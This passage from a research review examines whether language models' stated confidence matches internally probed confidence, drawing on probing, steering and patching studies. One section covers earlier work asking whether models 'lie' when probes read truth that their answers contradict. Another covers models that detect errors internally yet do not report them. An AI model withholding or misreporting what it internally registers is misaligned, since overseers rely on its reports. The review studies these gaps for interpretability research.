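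*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) illustrates this risk. The study asked six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. On short chat messages, probes separated the two kinds of text with a typical AUROC of about 0.83, while many of the models' own answers scored at or below the chance level of 0.5. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached about 0.89, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary alone, and the models may not have formed any judgement about authorship.

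Training a probe on stated confidence makes it agree with the model's reports, so agreement under the same wording is not evidence of anything further. Testing the probe on a new wording helps, but only if researchers also choose the token and layer carefully. A probe on the last layer's vectors can predict "90" under any wording just because the model is about to write "90". A better test is to apply the probe to activations from before the request for confidence and check whether it predicts how the stated number changes between wordings.

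The comparison also has to use the same activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) fitted probes for correctness and for stated confidence at the same tokens and layers, which rules out differences in the prompt. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes on activations from after a solution are mostly better calibrated than probes on activations from before it. So a probe on activations from the question and a confidence report given after the answer may differ only because the model has done more computation in between.

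In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect planted errors, a label further from confidence. They gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. The probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 for kinds of error missing from the probes' training data. When the models had to state a confidence, they used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Goel and colleagues take this to mean that the models represent the error internally but don't report it.

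However, the probe detects a mistake in an earlier step, whereas the stated confidence is about the final answer. The same probe could not predict which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. This is limited evidence, because Goel and colleagues did not train a probe on that outcome, and the models solved at most 31% of the problems without planted errors, which left few right answers for an error to change. Replacing the wrong value reduced the share of cases the probe flagged from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion. What the probe detected was probably not the immediate cause of the mistakes, and Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is readable.

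### Similar ranking but different numbers

Two measures of confidence can rank answers equally well and still give different numbers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model reads articles, writes out its reasoning, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer will prove right. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the answer would prove right. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and stated confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence.

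Most of that gap may come from the scale on which the model states its confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44, and doing the same at other levels, would remove much of the error without changing the order of the forecasts or using the activations. The probe had in effect received this correction already, because its training included the outcomes of many forecasts. These figures fit a single estimate that the model reports on a distorted scale, but they also fit two separate estimates of similar quality.

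A distorted scale cannot fully explain the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model without special training in forecasting. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.691, while the probe had one of 0.783. After the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning already contained a probability, the probe's lead was 0.110. A fixed change of scale cannot alter an AUROC, so the probe must have used information that the stated confidence lacked. This does not show that the information was part of a confidence state in the model, because the probe had learned from 11,835 labelled attempts.

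The forecasting study also comes close to testing whether internal and stated confidence shift together. The team removed one article from the prompt in 1,303 cases and inserted a misleading article in another 489, then compared the changes in the probe's reading and in stated confidence. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.64 and went in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 while the written reasoning stayed much the same, and the directions still matched in 78.5% of them.

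Question difficulty explains this result less easily than it explains agreement in ranking. But an article gives the model new evidence, and two separate mechanisms affected by the same evidence should often shift in the same direction. A paraphrase adds no evidence, so matching shifts between paraphrases would be harder to explain by separate mechanisms. The misleading articles also swayed the model on about 84% of the questions, so both measures may often have moved because the model had switched to a new answer.

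Sarfati and colleagues also had a 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer without reasoning. Its average stated confidence in each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average after reasoning, and in 67% of cases it gave the answer it most often reached by reasoning. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's earlier finding that different pieces of reasoning about the same case led to noticeably different probabilities, because averaging over several runs hides the variation between them. Together, the results suggest that the prompt largely determines how confidence differs between questions, while reasoning adds variation within each question.

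### Accuracy and stated confidence along different directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared probes for accuracy and for stated confidence in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to solve a problem, to rate only its confidence that it could solve it, or to rate its confidence and then solve it (the joint prompt). They measured accuracy by how often the model was right in 50 attempts.

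In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for accuracy explained 55% of the variance on test questions, and the best probe for stated confidence explained 85%. The cosine between the weight vectors of the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar note that a low cosine alone does not show that two probes measure unrelated things. They therefore found ten directions that predicted accuracy and removed them all from the activations. Probes could still predict stated confidence with 96% to 99% of the original R-squared. When they instead removed ten directions for stated confidence, probes for accuracy kept 72% to 96% of their R-squared. As a check, they also tried to predict each quantity after removing its own ten directions, and R-squared fell to about zero.

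These tests are evidence against the simplest explanation of bad reporting, in which the model has one good estimate and always reports it on the same distorted scale. If that were true, the two probes would rank the questions in nearly the same order, and removing one probe's directions would make the other's predictions much worse. But part of the result follows from the choice of labels. If a model's stated confidence has little to do with how often it is right, a probe that predicts stated confidence and a probe that predicts accuracy must give nearly unrelated readings, however the model produces its stated confidence.

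The relation between confidence and accuracy also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation at low confidence from the average at high confidence, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 under the prompt that asked only for a rating. Under the joint prompt, it fell as low as −0.63, which means the directions partly opposed each other.

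Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with judging it. That explanation is doubtful because they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and the joint prompt asked for the rating first. The prompts also ended differently, one with "Confidence:" and the other with instructions for setting out the answer. Poulis and colleagues had found that changing the end of the prompt can by itself turn a probe's direction, so the reversal may come from a change in what the model was about to write.

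Miao and Ungar also steered stated confidence. Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems rose from 18% at a steering strength of −0.75 to 86% at +0.75. They found the steering direction by asking each question with different notes, some urging caution and others self-belief, and comparing the model's activations when it stated high and low confidence. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but it also removes whatever makes the model more confident about one question than another, which is the variation a credence would track. The direction may therefore mainly reflect how the model adjusts its stated confidence to instructions.

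They then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question. The calibration error on mathematics problems fell from 36.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B. Because the researchers themselves carried information from the accuracy direction to the confidence direction, this shows that they could correct the reports, but not that the model ever makes the same connection.

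### What post-training changes

Most of these studies measure answer confidence, but one of Laubrock's experiments is closer to credence in a proposition. It presents statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", asks whether they are true or false, and takes the log-odds of "True" against "False". Laubrock compared these answers with two probes. One had learned from negated statements like this one and the other from plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India". Converted to AUROC, the results on negated statements for two of the models were as follows:

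| Model | Probe fitted to negated statements | Probe fitted to plain statements | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5, base | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Apertus 1.5, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fine-tuned versions had learned to imitate example conversations, usually the first stage of post-training. Laubrock concludes that the base models already represented whether the negated statements were true, and that fine-tuning corrected how their answers used this information.

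The perfect scores in the table's first column of results do not establish that the base models represented truth. A negated statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe fitted only to negated statements can therefore succeed by detecting whether the two belong together and reversing the sign, without any representation of what "not" does to the sentence. In the base models, the probe fitted to plain statements ranked the false statement above the true one in more than 80% of pairs of negated statements, as one would expect if it largely ignored the negation. A single probe that worked on plain and negated statements together would be much better evidence that the base models represented truth.

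Laubrock's patching experiments suggest that fine-tuning changed OLMo 2 and Apertus in different ways. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statement itself. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% at any layer, while copying those of the tokens after the statement transferred 96% by layer 10. The "represented but misread" explanation therefore fits Apertus better than OLMo 2.

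Post-training tended to make the models' answers about authorship worse. The average loss was equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41, but it was sensitive to wording. Laubrock repeated each of 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, once with a paraphrased prompt and once with the question placed before the text. Only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a loss under all three prompts.

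Even the effect of explicit evidence depended on word order. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Someone who takes the stated share as the prior probability should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, when the share goes from 20% to 80%. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the log-odds shifted by 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first and by 5.61 when it gave the human share first. The two sentences contain the same information, so a credence that responded only to content would have shifted equally in both cases.

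Laubrock then tested directly whether training can decide which information controls an answer, by training copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of who had written a news text. On a separate set of newspaper texts, the answers of copies trained with correct labels reached the equivalent of an AUROC of about 0.94, against 0.48 with random labels. On the chat messages, the figure for copies trained with correct labels fell to about 0.34. Probes for authorship worked about as well as before in both cases. The chat answers of the copies trained with correct labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with scores from a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the original base model, compared with 0.04 for random labels.

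The fine-tuning had apparently made the answers depend on a feature that was already in the activations, and they still depended on it where it was misleading. The activations may contain several quantities that could control a report, and training may determine which of them does. This makes it harder to treat reports as distortions of a single internal confidence.

### Four measures after a user's reply

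*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) varied the user's next message rather than the question. After a model answered a factual question, the user asked again, agreed, or proposed a right or wrong answer. On the same conversations, Tran tracked stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and the output of a probe. The probe was trained to predict correctness from first answers and then kept fixed.

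In Qwen2.5-7B, the four measures changed differently. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy stayed level or rose, while the probability of the answer's tokens often increased. The probability of "true" hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. If the model then switched from a right answer to a wrong one, that probability fell by 0.85 on average. The probe's reading rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose for 79 of 80 questions on which the model repeated a wrong answer.

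Tran argues that if two measures respond to different interventions and disagree about the same conversation, they cannot both estimate a single underlying confidence. The argument resembles VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test and, like that test, rules out only a credence that is the sole influence on all four measures. Stated confidence might still depend on a shared credence while also falling a little with every turn, which would make it a biased estimate of that credence.

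The evidence from the probe is also fragile. Its reading rose on 79 of 80 questions, as expected if second answers simply shift the activations along the probe's direction. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the reading fell when a right answer became wrong. But the pattern replicated on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B after Tran cleaned its answers. It did not replicate for four other models.

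### One estimate badly reported or two states

Before these studies, some researchers had interpreted such disagreements as evidence that language models lie, because a probe could classify a statement correctly when the model's answer was wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with two models that are now very old, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and divided the disagreements into three types. In "confabulation", the model is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some inputs and the model's answers do better on others. Liu and colleagues used the word "deception" because earlier papers had, and did not mean that the models intended to deceive.

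Liu and colleagues found that confident contradictions were rare on two of their three datasets. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain cases, which is unsurprising because the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models had not. On a set of science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different prediction pathways in the model, which is an early version of the claim that there are two states. Their evidence does not establish this claim, because averaging two noisy readings of a single estimate can also be more accurate than either reading. Each experiment used a single prompt template. Liu and colleagues tried other question formats and saw no striking change in the results, but left a systematic comparison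 of prompts to later work.

Miao and Ungar take the opposite view and call poor stated confidence a readout failure, meaning that the model has a good estimate but does not put it into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* offers some support. Before training, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes at different layers and tokens reached 0.62 to 0.84. The model was then fine-tuned on 2,000 questions to state a confidence that matched how many of its ten sampled answers were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774 on new questions, compared with 0.501 when the training targets were shuffled. However, this was an unplanned second attempt, made after the planned version had lowered the AUROC to 0.509. The trained model also stated almost nothing but "5%" and "95%".

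We would expect such quick learning if the model already had the estimate and only had to learn to report it, but fine-tuning can also build a new estimate from whatever the activations contain, as training a probe does. For the same reason, in any study where a probe outperforms the model's report, the better estimate may exist only in the probe, and the report may accurately reflect a worse estimate inside the model.

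A further possibility lies between the two readings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* suggests that two measures of confidence can be partly independent because each captures only some of the information in a richer internal state. Reports would then have a common source, but it would not be a single number. For example, a model might represent how familiar a film is separately from how well the director fits it, and might weight the two differently depending on how it is asked for its confidence.

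Checking whether internal and reported confidence shift together under several kinds of change can help show whether a model has one estimate that it reports badly or two separate states. If it has one estimate, an instruction to be cautious could lower the report without changing the estimate, but anything that changes the estimate should also change the report, unless the report is stuck near its maximum. If it has two states, researchers should be able to find changes that move each without the other. Tran's results roughly fit this pattern, but the test needs reports that can both rise and fall, which small models rarely give.

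The difference between a model's stated confidence and the probe's prediction can also show whether the probe missed something. Suppose the model states 0.9 for a question and the probe predicts 0.4. If the excess is noise from the reporting step, it should not recur under other wordings or help predict whether the model will bet on its answer. If it does both, the stated confidence contains information the probe missed. Recurrence alone would not show this, because a probe that misjudges a question under one wording may misjudge it under the others.

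Neither test can replace an intervention on the quantity the probe measures. If changing that quantity changes stated confidence under every wording, the quantity influences stated confidence, even if stated confidence reflects it poorly. If the change affects only other behaviour, such as whether the model abstains, this suggests that separate internal states drive that behaviour and stated confidence. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information the probe detects.

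## Interventions that locate the source of a confidence report

Three studies from 2026, by overlapping teams at Google DeepMind, changed a model's activations and recorded the effects on its stated confidence, its choice between answering and abstaining, and its judgement of whether its own answer was right. All three measured confidence in an answer, not credence in a fixed proposition, and none compared rewordings of a question. But they give evidence about where in a run a confidence report comes from, which researchers need before they can test whether different wordings share a source.

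### Five kinds of intervention

Suppose a prompt contains, in order, the question "Who directed *Fight Club*?", the answer "David Fincher", a line break, a request to rate confidence in the answer, and a final colon. The model then writes its rating. The line break is a token, and the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the line break depend on the question and the answer but not on the request that follows.

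To find a direction for steering, researchers average the activations at one position and layer over runs with high confidence, and subtract the average over runs with low confidence. If the averages were (2, 1) and (1, 3), the direction would be (1, −2). Researchers then add a multiple of this direction to the activations in a new run, or subtract it from them.

Corrupt-and-restore patching starts by damaging a run. The researchers replace the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages over other answers, so the model can no longer tell what the answer was and its confidence collapses. They then put back the original activation at one position and layer, leave everything else damaged, and measure how much of the lost confidence returns:

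recovery = (restored − damaged) / (original − damaged)

If average confidence falls from 0.95 in the original run to 0.05 in the damaged run, and the restoration raises it to 0.27, the recovery is 0.22 / 0.90, or 24%.

Within a run, mean ablation replaces only one activation with its average over runs with high and low confidence, which removes whatever was specific to the question.

A swap inserts an activation from a run on a different question. This can disrupt the receiving run whatever the activation contains, so researchers also need swaps between runs with the same confidence. Suppose the model is very confident in its answer to a question about *Fight Club*. If an activation from another high-confidence run lowers its confidence by 0.05, and one from a low-confidence run lowers it by 0.25, then 0.20 of the 0.25 fall depends on the confidence of the run that supplied the activation.

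Attention lets one position use information from others. At each layer, it gives every earlier position a weight, and researchers can block attention to a position by setting its weight to zero. For example, they can stop the final colon from receiving information directly from the line break.

An activation is sufficient for a report if it can produce the report, or part of it, when the other relevant information is missing. It is necessary if the report changes without it. The five interventions test different properties, and each can fail for reasons unrelated to the question:

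| Intervention | An effect shows that | A missing effect may only mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | A change along the direction is enough to move the report | The researchers chose a poor direction |
| Corrupt-and-restore patching | The activation is sufficient for the part that returns | The model needs several positions at once |
| Mean ablation | The activation is necessary for the part that disappears | Another position holds the same information |
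| Swap | The activation is sufficient to carry over some of the donor's confidence | The recipient's other activations outweigh it |
| Attention blocking | The direct route is necessary | The information takes another route |

### A signal at the line break

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* applied all five interventions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model first answered questions from TriviaQA. In a new prompt, it then received each question with its answer and had to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence at the final colon, when it has to write a label, or earlier, at the line break before the request.

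The steering direction came from 25 runs rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". The model had answered correctly in all 50, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. On 200 new questions with an average confidence of 0.55, adding the direction at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but at later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

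The researchers ran patching on 200 questions that the model had rated with high confidence. Damaging the answer lowered confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered nothing. Restoring the final colon at a late layer recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model computes its reply directly from that position. Mean ablation showed the same order. Ablating the line break caused partial disruption around layer 25, and ablating the colon did so after layer 30.

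Patching alone cannot show that the activation at the line break represents confidence, because it might only record which answer the model gave, and the model might compute its confidence in that answer at later tokens. The researchers therefore swapped activations into 400 high-confidence and 400 low-confidence recipients, matching donors to recipients by question and answer length. Low-confidence donors lowered confidence in high-confidence recipients, and high-confidence donors raised it in low-confidence recipients, both by more than in the same-confidence controls. The increase is informative because an activation that merely failed to fit the new question might lower confidence but would be unlikely to raise it. The effect peaked at layer 26.

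The inserted activation could still encode the donor's question and answer in enough detail for later layers to assess them. The steering results make this less likely, because averaging over 25 unrelated questions removes most of the information specific to any one of them.

An intervention may also push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use. The researchers checked this by measuring the cosine between the changed and original activations. Steering at strength 2 kept the line-break activations within the usual range of cosines between different questions. At strength 5, the cosine fell to 0.992, whereas 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.998, although the paper describes all its interventions as staying within natural variation. Still, a change of similar size one token later had no effect, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect of steering.

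The researchers traced how the signal reaches the final colon by switching to a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocking attention in 12 layers at a time. The digit changed in about 21% of cases when the colon could not attend to the line break, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. About 10% changed in a control that blocked the token after the line break, so up to half of the 21% may be general disruption. Blocking the colon from the question and answer also changed only about 10%. When the line break could not attend to the answer, about 20% of digits changed, and the effect peaked earlier, at layers 22 to 28. This order is consistent with information moving from the answer to the line break, and later from the line break to the colon.

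The paper concludes that the model does not compute its confidence on request. The evidence for this is good at the final colon but weaker at the tokens between the line break and the colon. With the longer prompt, preventing all later tokens from drawing on the answer changed the first token of the rating in 70% of cases. Letting only the line break draw on the answer reduced this to 40%, so some tokens in the request must also have used the answer directly.

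The paper calls the process "cached retrieval", but the cache lasts only for one run and is not a credence stored in the weights. The activations at the line break depend on the exact words of the question, so the model may compute a different value for a paraphrase. The results therefore fit a fresh estimate for each prompt at least as well as they fit a single stored credence.

### What the probes explain

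The researchers also asked whether stated confidence is merely a report of how probable the answer's tokens were. They measured this with R-squared, the share of the variance in stated confidence that a regression explains on questions it was not fitted to. The paper gives several such figures, and they refer to different things:

| R-squared | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | The average log-probability of the answer's tokens |
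| 0.10 | Six summaries of those log-probabilities together, including the average, minimum and maximum |
| 0.38 | What the line break's activations at layer 40 add to the six summaries |
| About 0.75 | The line break's activations alone, in a regression with a different penalty on large weights |
| About 0.2 | The activations at the colon before the answer, alone, with the same penalty as for the 0.75 |

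The paper's main text presents 0.38 as the variance that the line break explains, but the appendix defines it as the gain over the token probabilities, so the two together explain about 0.48 of the variance. The penalty probably accounts for most of the gap between 0.48 and 0.75, because a regression on 5,376 numbers from 3,000 questions overfits easily.

These figures are good evidence that stated confidence is not a simple readout of the answer's token probabilities. The average token probability was slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71, but the model's ratings barely followed it. The figures are weaker evidence for the paper's further suggestion that the line break holds an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A vector of 5,376 numbers contains much more information than six summaries do,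 including the topic, and any of it might help predict the rating.

Probes could also read stated confidence much better from the token after the line break than from the colon before the answer. But steering, patching, ablation and swaps at the token after the line break had no specific effect. This token can attend to the line break, so its activations may contain a trace of the confidence signal that no later position uses. A probe that transfers perfectly between wordings could be reading such a trace.

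### Copies of the same information

With the longer prompt, blocking every later token from using the line break changed the first token of the rating in only about 20% of cases, so the model usually reached the same label without it. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, ablating the line break had no more effect than ablating the next token, although restoring it in a damaged run brought back much of the model's confidence. Probes extracted about as much information about stated confidence from the end of the written reasoning as from the line break, so the model could have used the reasoning instead.

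Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found clearer evidence of such redundancy when they removed two positions together. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked it to reply "Y" or "N" to whether each was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. They measured how well it told them apart with a standard statistic from psychology:

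d′ = z(share of right answers confirmed) − z(share of wrong answers confirmed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that confirms right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

On the 1,000 questions used for interventions, damaging the answer lowered d′, which measures how well the model detects its errors, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring either of two later positions recovered nothing, although probes could predict the model's reply from both. The line break was therefore sufficient for most of the model's error detection, but ablating it in an undamaged run never changed d′ by more than 0.062.

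The last token of the answer explains the difference. Ablating it at layer 22 reduced d′ to −0.21, but ablating it at layer 30 did not reduce it, presumably because later positions already contained the necessary information. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token alone left d′ at 0.82. Ablating the line break mattered only when the last answer token was ablated too, which reduced d′ to 0.31.

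Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the last answer token and the line break carry the same evaluation of the answer. They acknowledge that the last answer token also contains the answer, which makes its role hard to interpret. The line break might therefore hold a backup of the answer as well as of a judgement about it.

A single credence is harder to identify if the model copies it to two positions. If different reports draw on different copies, changing one copy will affect some reports and not others, just as it would if the model had two separate stores. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to intervene before the copying. A change there should alter every report, whereas no single point would do so if the stores were separate.

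### One location under several formats

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that the line break was important whether the model gave a label or a number from 0 to 100. Both formats may report the same internal variable, but the evidence does not establish this.

The two prompts contain the same words up to the line break and differ only in what follows. Activations cannot depend on later tokens, so the activation vector at the line break must be nearly identical under both formats. The experiments show that both kinds of report depend on this vector, but not that they depend on the same part of it. Labels might depend on one direction in the vector and numbers on another, and steering with a direction built separately for each format would still work.

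To test directly whether the two formats share a representation, researchers could build a direction from confidence labels and use it to steer numerical confidence reports. They could also move later activations from a run with one format into a run with the other. The researchers report neither experiment. They also left paraphrases to future work, and finding that two formats share a location is not evidence that two wordings of a question share a confidence value.

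One comparison in the paper suggests that the form of the request strongly affects the confidence a model reports. Gemma rated each answer twice with the same ten labels, once with the instructions before the question and once with them after the answer. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.63. Gemma always chose its most probable token, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.

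The yes-or-no experiments show the same pattern in another format, and again they identify the location more clearly than the variable stored there. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe at the line break to predict whether the model would confirm its answer. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the log-odds of "Y" against "N", but only at 0.60 with the confidence the model had stated earlier. Another probe at the same position predicted which of the model's revised answers would be right, with a modest AUROC of 0.614, while the model's stated confidence and other outputs did no better than chance. The vector at the line break therefore seems to contain more than one useful quantity.

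The direction for confirming an answer also did not work equally well across tasks. Kumaran and colleagues used a second task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on that task scored 0.934 on trivia, compared with 0.986 for a probe trained on trivia, which gives a transfer ratio of 0.89. The trivia probe scored only 0.587 on the sentence task, compared with 0.868 for the probe trained on it, a ratio of 0.24. As with failed transfer between wordings, this weak transfer does not rule out a direction common to both tasks.

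### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A state that represents confidence should influence more than confidence ratings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in a four-phase experiment with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers.

In the first phase, the model had to choose one of the answers. The researchers rescaled its probability for the chosen option to match how often such answers were right, and used a separate prompt to get its stated confidence. In the second phase, the model could also abstain by choosing option 5. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. At a rescaled probability of about 0.77, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as question difficulty, the ease of finding relevant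 text, or any single measure of the question's content.

The third phase steered Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly when it could abstain, and calculated a margin for each:

margin = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

The steering vector was the difference between the average activations at the last token of the prompt in 25 runs with large margins and in 25 with small ones. The runs were balanced by how often the model had chosen each option number. On 500 other questions, the model abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The effect was largest at layer 31.

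In the last phase, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The model abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it applied the rule too cautiously. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%, and used the one that worked best. Rewording the instruction can therefore change a model's behaviour drastically, perhaps without changing its confidence in its answers, but the experiment did not measure internal confidence under each paraphrase.

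The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention came through each of two possible routes. One was a shift in confidence, measured as the change in the margin. The other was a shift in policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same confidence. The effect through each route is how much steering changes the mediator multiplied by how much the mediator changes abstention. For confidence, these values were 0.11 and −5.15, and their product before rounding was −0.55. The paper attributes 67% of the total effect of −0.82 to confidence and 26% to policy.

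The 67% is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative. The confidence mediator is the change in that margin, and anything that changed the model's choice would also have changed the margin. If steering had only made the model less likely to write "5", the analysis would still have attributed much of the effect to confidence. The direction has a similar weakness, because the researchers built it from differences in the margin at the token where the model chooses.

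Better evidence comes from the first phase, when the models could not abstain. A 0.1 increase in Gemma's confidence in that phase reduced its odds of abstaining later by about 43%, after the researchers controlled for question difficulty. In all four models tested, stated confidence and rescaled probability each improved predictions of abstention when added to the other.

Probes gave similar results. At the last token before the answer, Gemma's activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, 27 percentage points more than rescaled probability alone did. They explained 58% of the variance in rescaled probability, 45 points more than stated confidence alone did. Once a regression included the activations, adding the other measure made no noticeable difference. The paper's case for a richer internal state behind both measures rests on these figures, but two separate representations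 at the same position would give the same result, because a regression can use the whole activation vector.

The same activations still predicted abstention, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the researchers removed the contribution of both confidence measures. So both measures miss a large part of what determines whether the model abstains.

### One source or more than one

The two studies appear to disagree about the last token before the answer. Steering there had a large effect on abstention in one study, but in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, steering, patching and ablation at the colon before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. One explanation is that the model has at least two sources of confidence, and might use one while choosing an answer and another when evaluating the finished answer.

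However, the same token has a different role in each experiment. In the abstention experiment, the model writes its choice right after this token. In the stated-confidence experiment, the prompt already contains the answer, and the rating comes many tokens later. The closest match to the token that controlled abstention is therefore the final colon before the rating, and steering there did change stated confidence. Steering at the token from which a model produces its output nearly always affects that output.

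The tasks also differ in what the model can evaluate before it answers. With a multiple-choice question, it has read every option and can already compare them, whereas an open question gives it no written answer to evaluate. In the probes, pre-answer activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence with options and only about 20% without them, which is consistent with this difference.

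The model chooses whether to abstain before it writes an answer, so the line break after the answer cannot influence that choice. If abstention and stated confidence have a common source, it must lie earlier, for example in how the model processes the question. The correlation between them suggests that they share something. In Gemma, stated confidence predicted abstention slightly better than rescaled probability did.

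Running both measures on the same questions would help settle this. Researchers could steer the token before the answer, keep the answer fixed, and see whether the later rating changes. They could also steer the line break after the answer and let the model withdraw the answer. If steering at the line break changed both the rating and the decision to withdraw, a common source after the answer would become more likely. If it changed only the rating, the model would probably be using different information for each.

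### Directions for reading and directions for steering

Researchers often steer a model along the weight vector of a successful probe. If the steering fails, they may conclude that the model doesn't use what the probe detects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found another possible reason for the failure.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is *s* + *n*, where *s* is 1 when confidence is high and −1 when it is low, and *n* is noise. The second is *n* alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves *s*, so its weights are (1, −1). But the average difference between high and low confidence is (2, 0), because the noise averages out. If later layers use only the first number, the best way to change the output is to move along (1, 0). A step of the same length along the probe's direction changes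 the first number only 0.71 times as much, and it also changes the second number, which doesn't affect the output.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ_W is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how far the formula ignores that covariance. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for variation within the classes, as the probe in the example does, while a very large λ gives the difference between the averages. For a fair comparison, the steering strength was adjusted so that each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

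The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, the best direction for probing was closer to the small-λ end than the best direction for steering. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between averages. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two often steered about equally well. Repeating the test at other layers showed the same separation between the best probing and steering directions in 59 of 60 combinations.

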